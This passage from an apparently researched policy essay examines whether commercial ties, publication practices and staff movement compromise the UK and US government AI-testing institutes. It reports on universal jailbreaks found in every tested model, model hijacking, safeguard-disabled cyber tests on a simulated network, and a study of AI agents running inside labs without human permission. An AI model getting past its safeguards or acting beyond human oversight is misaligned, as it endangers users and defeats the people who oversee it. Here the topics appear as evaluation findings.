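Supporters of the British memoranda could argue that they help AISI. One stated aim of the OpenAI memorandum is to give AISI more information, and a lab that hopes to sell software to British hospitals for the next 20 years probably won't want to annoy the government over a safety test.

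The history of the testing agreements is inconclusive on this point. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed in 2023 to let British officials test their models, well before any of them signed a memorandum. By Anthropic's account, its work with the British and American institutes grew from initial consultations into a continuing partnership over the year to September 2025. Anthropic signed its British memorandum midway through that period. The memorandum may have helped, but so may the trust built by working together, and the American institute got similar access without one.

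The events of September 2026 don't fit well with the argument that business ties decide access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 even though its British deal was going well, since the government had chosen the company to help build an assistant for GOV.UK. OpenAI had paused Stargate UK in April but still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Two cases can't settle the question, especially when a third party was interfering, but they suggest that how a commercial deal is going matters less than what the lab's own government wants.

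The American government had more leverage over Anthropic than Britain did. Britain could have dropped the company from a website project. The American government had already stopped foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models and ordered federal agencies to stop using all of them. Another American ban would have come at a bad time, because Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell.

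The argument also has a problem that does not depend on Washington. A minister must be willing to lose a data centre to use it as leverage. In the hypothetical data-centre case, the minister badly wants the contract, so the lab has little reason to believe a threat to cancel it. Wanting an investment more weakens a government's bargaining position and strengthens its conflict of interest.

Deals between governments did not protect AISI's access either. A year after Britain and the United States promised to advance the partnership between their two institutes, the White House was asking labs to withhold their models from AISI. The Straits Times presents the reversal in October as part of a softer American stance on international safety work and does not mention British investment deals. The wider relationship may still have helped, since newspapers would rarely report private diplomacy.

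The American government may be better placed to trade investment for safety commitments, because the labs need more from it. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary controls, including independent audits, and that at the same event he backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition. The companies may have accepted audits partly to get that support. They may equally have wanted to avoid binding rules and offered audits they found acceptable, in which case the government gave them more than it received.

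Google DeepMind would be a better test of whether a deal can secure access. Its memorandum contains the firmest promise to AISI of the three, and the lab is based in London, though an American company owns it. The reports of the White House's request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether officials also approached Google or what Google would have done.

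## What evaluators publish about the labs

However much access testers have, the public learns what they found only if someone publishes it. The published record is also the best place for outsiders to look for signs that evaluators are softening their findings, since outsiders can't observe ministers' private conversations. AISI has published several findings that labs or ministers might have preferred it not to, but the record also has gaps, which are hard to interpret.

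### Who sees a draft, and what they take out

The lab usually learns of the findings early, because testers tell it about flaws so that it can fix them. It will also want to check the report for trade secrets. Security officials have their own reasons to see the findings early. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design of AISI's hardest simulated network. When AISI published the results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, so it had presumably seen the results in advance. Ministers could also ask to see a draft, because AISI is part of the government. Any of these readers might ask for a change for a good reason or a bad one, and people reading the final report couldn't tell which.

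Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious people, or it is commercially sensitive. The first reason would apply even if publication could not harm any company. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. If AISI published one, anybody could use it immediately, and the lab might need weeks to block it.

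This justifies hiding how a jailbreak works, but not that it exists or how long it took to find. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, would like evaluators to share more than verdicts. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A verdict on that question depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so readers need the evidence behind it. The argument matters less for a hacking test, where a model either gets into the network or doesn't.

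### Jailbreaks in every system

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in its test results. The report drew on two years of work and more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). On average, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In parts of chemistry and biology, they far surpassed experts with PhDs.

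The AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and reported this under the heading "Model safeguards are improving, but remain vulnerable to jailbreaks". The heading starts with the good news, but the text is much blunter than the invented minister's sentence about "areas where safeguards could be strengthened". An office set on protecting the labs would probably not have said that the testers found jailbreaks in every system.

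The encouraging result came from comparing two models released six months apart. An expert took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other.

AISI did not name the two models, which makes the figure harder to interpret. If one lab built both, its safeguards improved greatly, but if they came from different labs, one may just have tried harder and the other may have made no progress. A hospital choosing between the two models would want to know which had the stronger safeguards.

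AISI had a legitimate reason to leave the names out, since attackers could have used them to target the weaker model. That reason no longer applies once the lab has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. But anonymity also benefits the labs, because customers have little reason to switch to a competitor when the bad results reflect on the whole industry.

### The hardest simulated network

A year later AISI did name a company. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the security firm SpecterOps helped build. The network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately weak path for models to find.

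Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

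The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are still alarming because a criminal gang could easily afford $168.

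OpenAI probably did not mind AISI's results much, however. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out its own "Critical" cyber rating. A model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, and AISI said its results supported this. Some customers may even have read AISI's report as a recommendation.

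A report on how well OpenAI's safeguards work would be a harder test of AISI's independence. In its safety overview, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy tests can't show whether this is true, because the cyber safeguards were off.

AISI may tend to name labs when it reports what their models can do, but not when it compares how easily their safeguards fail. It named OpenAI when it reported on the Astra models and on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, according to its list of publications. The Trends Report, which compared safeguards, left out the labs' names. A lab would probably prefer this arrangement, but so would a security official who didn't want to help attackers. AISI's August report on Mythos 5 is an exception, because it was embarrassing and still named Anthropic.

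### A warning the prime minister wanted

AISI's most prominent warning was a letter that its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. In a passage Burnham read to MPs, they wrote that AI might "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were highly uncertain. They also discussed whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement.

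This would not reassure investors, but it supported what Burnham already wanted to say. No. 10 published it about ten minutes after a press release from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Burnham called on nations to keep humans in control of AI. He told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, so his office had evidently prepared.

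Some of the labs may have welcomed it too. The Straits Times reported that Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors sent the letter. He told MPs, according to the transcript Byrne published, that people in the labs thought intervention was needed and that "even they are becoming worried".

### Results that came late or not at all

AISI reported in a review of 2025 that it had tested more frontier systems that year than ever before. Its count includes 30 or more models, but the public can't match each model to its results because the Trends Report combines the results. Some results may have gone only to the lab and to ministers.

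A result may go unpublished for reasons other than suppression. Testers may have run out of time, found the same thing as in the previous model, found something too dangerous to describe, or stopped a test halfway because the lab replaced the model. But a minister who wanted to suppress a result could plausibly give any of these reasons.

When AISI does publish results, the public may already have the model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network from 10 to 13 November and published the results 18 days later, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September, although AISI may not have finished building the network by then.

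Eighteen days is quick for a technical report, and publishing sooner might have revealed an unannounced product. OpenAI had also paused Stargate UK in April, so there was no obvious British deal to protect. The timing still limits the report's use to the public. A business deciding on launch day whether to adopt the model had only OpenAI's account of it, and a warning published after the launch comes too late for anyone to postpone it.

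### Chinese models and American ones

The American record is more lopsided. In September 2025 the American evaluator, then called CAISI, published a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of a model working for someone else. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and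 shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

The evaluator used to publish reports on American models as well. In late 2024, under President Biden, it and AISI released joint findings on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It had stopped publishing such reports by August 2026. Its chemistry benchmark doesn't replace them, because Scale AI ran the tests.

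The DeepSeek reports use American models as the standard of comparison. The reports show that American models are harder to hijack than DeepSeek's, but that does not make them secure. Within three months of the first report, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

CAISI did not simply choose tests that made DeepSeek look bad. In a later evaluation, NIST called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model to date and published scores for it beside those of its American rivals, including these:

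| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Public software test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CAISI's own software test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's at mathematics and nearly matched it in science. On the public software test it was seven percentage points behind OpenAI's, but on the test CAISI built itself the gap was 34 points. An innocent explanation is that the model may have seen the public test's questions during training, which would inflate its score. Careful evaluators keep some questions secret for this reason, but that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether CAISI's test happens to suit American models.

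Factors other than favouritism also help explain the number of reports on Chinese models, and even an evaluator with no national bias would probably publish more about DeepSeek than about American labs. President Trump told federal agencies to evaluate foreign AI in his AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and could not lose access by criticising them. American labs share unreleased models voluntarily, under agreements that did not provide for public transparency.

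These explanations don't entirely rule out favouritism by the government. Someone chose to order public reports on foreign models and not on domestic ones, and the evaluator's duties include helping American industry. American companies release open models too, and the evaluator could publish a similar report on one of them, with a headline about the model's shortcomings. Such a report would make the explanation based on access more plausible, but favouritism would look more likely if years passed without one.

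CAISI's choice of which models to examine in public is a concern, because accurate reports on one country's models can still give a misleading picture of the industry. Nothing in the DeepSeek reports suggests that CAISI invented a result.

### When the company holds the pen

A private evaluator doesn't have to please a minister, but it can still lose control of what it publishes. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

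METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. METR could share those conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, and even Anthropic's staff might find it hard to say which mattered more.

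The redactions matter because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and Cotra objects to this. Byrne raised the redactions when he questioned Burnham on 30 November.

METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that some evidence is missing and roughly what it covers. In the earlier example of clean reports, suppression did harm because readers could not distinguish a suppressed finding from no finding. AISI's web page for the Zero Energy report has no statement about redactions, so its readers can't tell whether anyone asked for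 any.

METR criticised Anthropic even though the company controlled the evidence. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May METR (2026) had written of a previous Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One of its complaints was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

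METR has also been unusually frank about how its need for access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The report states that any company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left.

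METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. AISI similarly left the names out of its comparison of safeguards.

AISI needs the goodwill of many of the same companies, so its staff have probably made similar choices at times. METR made them even though it was not trying to attract a data centre. A cautious sentence in an AISI report is therefore only weak evidence that a minister's wish for investment influenced the wording, because AISI might have written the same sentence to keep its access.

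### What a list of tests would reveal

None of this comes close to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, which requires evidence that an industry deliberately and effectively pushed policy away from the public interest. No published draft contains a finding that was later dropped from an AISI report, and no published message shows a lab asking for such a change. The American evaluator's silence about American models is more suspicious, but the public evidence doesn't show that the labs asked for it. Anthropic certainly removed evidence from METR's assessment, but it did so under an agreement with a private organisation, which is not the same as influencing a government.

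The record doesn't prove that the evaluators are free of influence either. AISI's published findings were mostly about the whole industry or consistent with what the company or the prime minister was already saying. There has been little public sign that AISI ever had a damaging result about one lab while ministers badly wanted that lab's investment.

Counting the bad results an institute publishes would take too long to reveal suppression. In the earlier example, a scrupulous institute reported flaws in 18% of its tests, and one that suppressed half of what it found reported them in 9%. Suppose an investigator waits for 100 tests and accuses the institute if it reported flaws in 11 or fewer. The investigator would catch the suppressing institute about four times in five and wrongly accuse the scrupulous one about one time in 20. But AISI took two years to test its first 30 or so models,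 so at that pace testing 100 would take more than six years.

A complete list of tests would be quicker. For each test, it would need to give the model, the dates, the kind of danger tested for, the testers' access, and whether anyone had published the result. If AISI had withheld a result, the list could give the reason in general terms, without explaining how to break anything. An investigator could then check whether results went unpublished more often when the government was negotiating with the lab.

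Comparing labs that have deals with labs that don't would be difficult in Britain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed memoranda in 2025 and few important labs remain without one. An investigator could instead compare the results that AISI published about each lab before and after that lab signed, since the three signed in different months. But AISI was growing and changing its methods that year, so a difference might have nothing to do with the deals.

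The American list would need to cover both domestic and foreign models. The problem would be publication if CAISI had tested American models as thoroughly as foreign ones but withheld the results. If it had barely tested the American models' safeguards, it might have no reports to release.

An investigator could use a suspicious pattern in either list to decide which drafts and messages to request, but the pattern would not show who had asked for a change.

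## Staff movement between governments and labs

Staff move in both directions between government testing institutes and frontier labs, a pattern usually called the revolving door. An evaluator who hopes to work for a lab, or still owns shares in it, may soften a report without being asked. The movement is hard to avoid because the labs employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. An institute that refused to hire them would have few experts, and one that forbade its staff to join a lab later would probably attract fewer recruits.

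Outsiders can't infer someone's motives from a career move alone. A tester who joins Anthropic may have planned the move for years or been approached only recently. Outsiders can sometimes check facts such as who owned which shares, when officials learned of a job offer and what conditions they set.

### Researchers who came from the labs

The New York Times found former OpenAI and Google employees at AISI, alongside academics and people from the intelligence agencies. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before she joined the British taskforce in 2023 and became AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had run an OpenAI team working on making language models behave as intended, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024.

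Former lab employees who join a government testing team are useful partly because they may know which documents to ask a lab for. They may also have friends at the lab and own shares in it.

People who leave a lab can easily still hold shares in it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios that he had left after four months, two months too early to keep any Anthropic shares. He still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Coxon had moved from one lab to another, but a researcher who left OpenAI for AISI could also still hold OpenAI equity.

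Suppose a tester still owns £1 million of shares in a lab, and a damaging report would lower the lab's value by 1%. The tester would lose £10,000, a little less than a month's pay at the top of AISI's ordinary scale. That is a real temptation, though most reports would presumably change a lab's value by much less.

British civil servants must declare shares that their official work could affect, and their department can tell them to sell. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to work on a specific matter that would affect their own financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. American ethics rules also generally bar new employees for a year from working on specific matters involving a former employer, unless their agency authorises it. A tester who had just left OpenAI would normally have to leave its models to colleagues, which is difficult for a small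 team that hired the tester for their knowledge of those models.

The public has little way to check individual testers' interests. The British government has published registers of interests for senior outside appointees, such as AISI's chair, but these don't cover the people who run the tests.

### How Ian Hogarth gave up his shares

The fullest of these records covers Ian Hogarth, who has chaired AISI and its predecessor since June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell within the institute's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, as well as his shares in Faculty, a British AI company that officials had not considered a problem. He kept a holding in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from it.

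DSIT's agreement with Hogarth set the sale price of his shares at their value when he became chair, even though he sold them later. He therefore couldn't profit from any later rise in the companies' value, including any rise his own institute caused. The New York Times' figures imply that Anthropic's value rose about 225-fold between early 2023 and May 2026. Shares worth £1,000 at the start could have grown to up to £225,000, although the company's later share issues would have reduced that. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the newspaper.

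Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope, to stay out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on what he learned as chair. The agreement exempts funds in which he is only a passive minority investor, so he could still have a small indirect interest in such a company.

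The sale is about as good a remedy as an individual conflict can have. It is easy to verify in principle and doesn't rely on anyone's self-control, whereas outsiders have to trust that Hogarth leaves the room when Plural discusses an AI company. However, DSIT last updated the register in February 2025, and it gives his term as ending that December, though he was still chair in May 2026.

### The pay gap

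AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A $2 million package, at the low end of that range, would be roughly ten times that maximum.

The pay gap has two opposing effects. People who accept a tenth of what they could earn probably care about the work, which should make them harder to influence. But some of them described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they plan to leave. Someone who expects to spend two years in government and the next 20 in the industry has more reason than a career civil servant to think about the industry's opinion.

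AISI's former leaders have not moved to labs so far. Oliver Ilott went on to run AI policy at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont returned to GCHQ. When Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026, the Cabinet Office cited personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair, a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. By contrast, the American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year.

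### When a British tester wants to join a lab

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* govern the jobs British officials take after leaving government. One of their aims is to avoid reasonable concern that the hope of a future job influenced an official's work. The rules apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and usually for one year to staff in lower grades, who presumably include most AI testers.

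Officials at director level and below need approval only if their case meets one of seven conditions. Two of these would cover almost any tester who joined a frontier lab: having had official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years, or having seen sensitive commercial information about its competitors. Someone who had tested Claude would meet the first condition by joining Anthropic and probably the second by joining OpenAI.

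The tester's own department can then approve the move outright, impose a waiting period of up to two years, or bar the tester from lobbying the government or working on particular subjects. The Cabinet Office's guidance also allows a department to advise that a job is unsuitable.

Two parts of that guidance fit AISI badly. Officials are not expected to take jobs in a sector for which they held "regulatory or commercial responsibility", but AISI regulates nobody, so the rule may not cover its testers. Departments are also meant to be more lenient with people returning to a former career. A researcher who went from OpenAI to AISI and back would benefit from this, although returning is the move most likely to cause concern in a tester's case.

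Departments publish their decisions only for the senior grades. DSIT's lists give the person's name, old post, new employer and conditions. They include Laura Gilbert, a director who left on 31 December 2024 and started as head of AI for government at the Ellison Institute the next day. DSIT (2026) records that Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, joined the Tony Blair Institute as an engineer 13 days after leaving. Neither went to a frontier lab. The department told both of them to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve their new employer while they remained in government. That condition would not be enough for a tester, who could affect a future employer's interests without discussing a contract.

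The public record is least complete for the staff whose moves matter most here, testers below senior rank. If a dozen testers had left AISI for labs last year, the official lists would show only those senior enough to be listed. Journalists could find some of the others on LinkedIn, but not enough to calculate a reliable departure rate, and they couldn't see what conditions the testers had agreed to.

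Until October 2025, an independent watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), advised on the most senior moves. Its functions then passed to two bodies (ACOBA, 2025). Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, and the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment. The change barely affects testers, since departments already handled the "vast majority" of applications, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

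The new system introduced one penalty. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister who announced the system, said that former ministers who seriously breach the rules will be expected to repay their severance pay. Anyone on a lab's salary could easily afford this. Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough warns final Acoba chair* (2025) reported that ACOBA's last chair thought the reforms should go further.

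The Civil Service Commission has also begun auditing departments' decisions about lower grades. Its *BARs Policy Review* (2026) set a deadline of autumn 2026, after the first audits, for recommending changes to the rules. The audits could at least show whether departments apply the rules consistently, which outsiders can't judge because the decisions are unpublished.

### The American rules

American law restricts what former federal employees do in a new job more than where they can work. They may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. These rules don't stop a government tester from joining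 a lab immediately after leaving and advising its staff behind the scenes.

The American rules are stricter about the period before the move. The law on financial interests treats a prospective employer's interests as the employee's own once the two start negotiating. A tester discussing a job with xAI would have to stop work on a test of xAI's model or risk prosecution. This rule is better targeted than a ban on lobbying, because any favour to a future employer would come before the tester left. But it depends on the tester disclosing the talks, and it doesn't cover someone who only hopes for a job offer from xAI.

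In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) abolished a requirement for former staff to get clearance before taking part in certain matters. The commission said that the rule duplicated other laws and had made it harder to hire economists and technologists, who faced no such restriction elsewhere in government. AI evaluators recruit from much the same group of people.

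### Rishi Sunak at Anthropic

Politicians decide whether a government tests AI models, though they don't run the tests themselves. Rishi Sunak created AISI as prime minister and left office in July 2024. In 2025 Anthropic asked him to become a paid, part-time senior adviser. ACOBA had to judge whether the role could look like a reward for his actions in office, and whether Anthropic might gain unfair access to government through him.

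ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. He had met the company's chief executive at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 with other companies present, but never alone. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically, and the government signed its memorandum with the company after he left office.

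ACOBA worried more about access. Given the intense lobbying over AI regulation, it thought that any contact Sunak started with the government on Anthropic's behalf would look like lobbying, whatever he intended. It therefore advised that he should never use privileged information from his time in office and that, for two years after leaving, he should not:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf;
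- advise on bids or contracts connected with the government's work;
- go beyond advice on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

Sunak described the role as something like an internal think tank and said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up. Anthropic agreed to the conditions and said other staff would deal with the British government.

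The time-limited conditions ran for two years from the day Sunak left office. Because 14 months had already passed, they applied for only about ten months and ended in July 2026. He must still keep privileged information to himself, and as an MP he can't lobby for pay.

ACOBA's reasoning was sound by the test it applied, but looking for decisions "specific to Anthropic" will rarely turn up much in an industry with so few companies. Sunak's most important decision for the labs was probably to have the government test their models by agreement instead of by law. That decision affected every lab, so it would not have looked like a favour to one. There were good reasons for it, including speed, and nothing in the record suggests he had a later job in mind.

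Sunak and his former Downing Street chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both went to Anthropic. Booth-Smith joined the external affairs team, and ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on his appointment appeared in June 2025. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* mentions other British politicians who have worked for technology companies, including George Osborne at OpenAI and Nick Clegg at Meta. Ministers now in office may not want such jobs, but they can see that labs offer them, even without receiving an offer themselves.

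### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, had worked on both the safety and growth sides of British AI policy before he joined a lab. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley Park summit, joined AISI's advisory board, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. He was also the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI.

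*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, lists direct holdings in about 40 companies, none of them a frontier lab. As opportunities adviser, he could not make new investments in AI, change his existing stakes without permission or take part in public purchasing decisions. He also had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the firm he co-founded, until ten weeks after his appointment ended. The published terms don't mention later employment by an AI company.

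The same document describes him as AISI's vice-chair and states that DSIT did "not anticipate" a conflict between that role and his job promoting AI opportunities. Officials were careful about a stake in a start-up but saw no problem in one person helping to guide the institute that tests AI and advising the prime minister on how the country could profit from it. Departments know how to handle individual conflicts like the first, but the standard forms don't cover the second, which reproduces the government's own conflict between testing AI and seeking to profit from it.

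Clifford stepped down as adviser in 2025. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*). He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which already had a commercial licence for Anthropic's products. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said he would take no part in ARIA's dealings with the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made purchasing decisions.

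Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what safeguards protected ARIA's independence, what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. She also asked whether a conflict could be too serious to resolve through recusal, meaning that the person steps aside from particular decisions.

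Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported on 7 September that Clifford had resigned before anyone had answered. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah called the decision right but said important questions remained. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied for the government on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had assessed whether he could stay. In August they agreed that he could, if he stepped aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from the company. The department's top official at the time approved the arrangement.

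Clifford was to remain chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and McDonald set tighter terms for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of any decision about the wider AI sector that might benefit Anthropic disproportionately. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how the limits were working. McDonald also asked officials to review how the new department handles conflicts of interest.

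The letter fully answers Onwurah's question about safeguards. It describes the assessment without giving the reasoning behind it, and it does not address her last question, about when recusal is not enough. Recusal would not be enough in Clifford's case, because the chair of a body that funds a great deal of AI research would have to step aside so often that he would struggle to do the job, and the other members would know why each time.

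Officials knew about the job a month before the public did, and neither the letter nor the announcements include the date when Clifford and Anthropic first discussed it. If a state evaluator's chair were in talks with a lab, a favourable report would be most valuable to them during those talks. ARIA doesn't test models, so no such report was at stake here, but a similar department would make the same sort of judgement about an evaluator's chair.

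### Studies that found favours for future employers

Researchers have studied the revolving door in industries with far more staff and better records than AI testing. The difficulty is always telling a favour from an honest judgement, because a good company deserves a good rating even if the person rating it is about to work there.

Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. If every agency raises a company's rating, its finances have probably improved, but if only the analyst who is about to join the company raises it, the new job may have influenced the rating. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left. The researchers found no such inflation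 in the same analysts' ratings of other companies, which makes it unlikely that the analysts were simply lenient with everyone.

Patent examiners seem to behave similarly. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared examiners' decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office with the jobs they later took, mostly at law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents received fewer citations, which suggests they were of lower quality.

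That wider leniency is a worrying result for AI. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a tester who might join one might join any of them. If testers were slightly lenient with every lab, comparing how they treated the lab that hired them with how they treated the rest would not reveal it.

### Studies that found rewards for skill

Other studies found patterns that fit the opposite story, in which people do their public job well because it advertises their ability.

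Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. To measure toughness, deHaan and colleagues looked at how much money the regulator recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether it named the company's chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the regulator had, on average, been tougher, though there was some evidence that those based in Washington had gone easy.

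Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) examined data on 245 credit rating analysts at Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate ones, and the prospect of such a job seemed to make analysts more accurate. These findings and those of Cornaggia and colleagues can both be right, because an analyst could work hard on a hundred ratings to impress the banks and still bias the one that matters to a particular employer.

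David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of public CVs to trace when American bank regulators changed jobs. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks hired regulators to repay leniency, more regulators should have left for banks when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues thought the pattern better fitted what they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks pay for people who understand the rules. But this also gives regulators a reason to make the rules complicated. AISI, which now helps to shape technical standards, could face a similar temptation.

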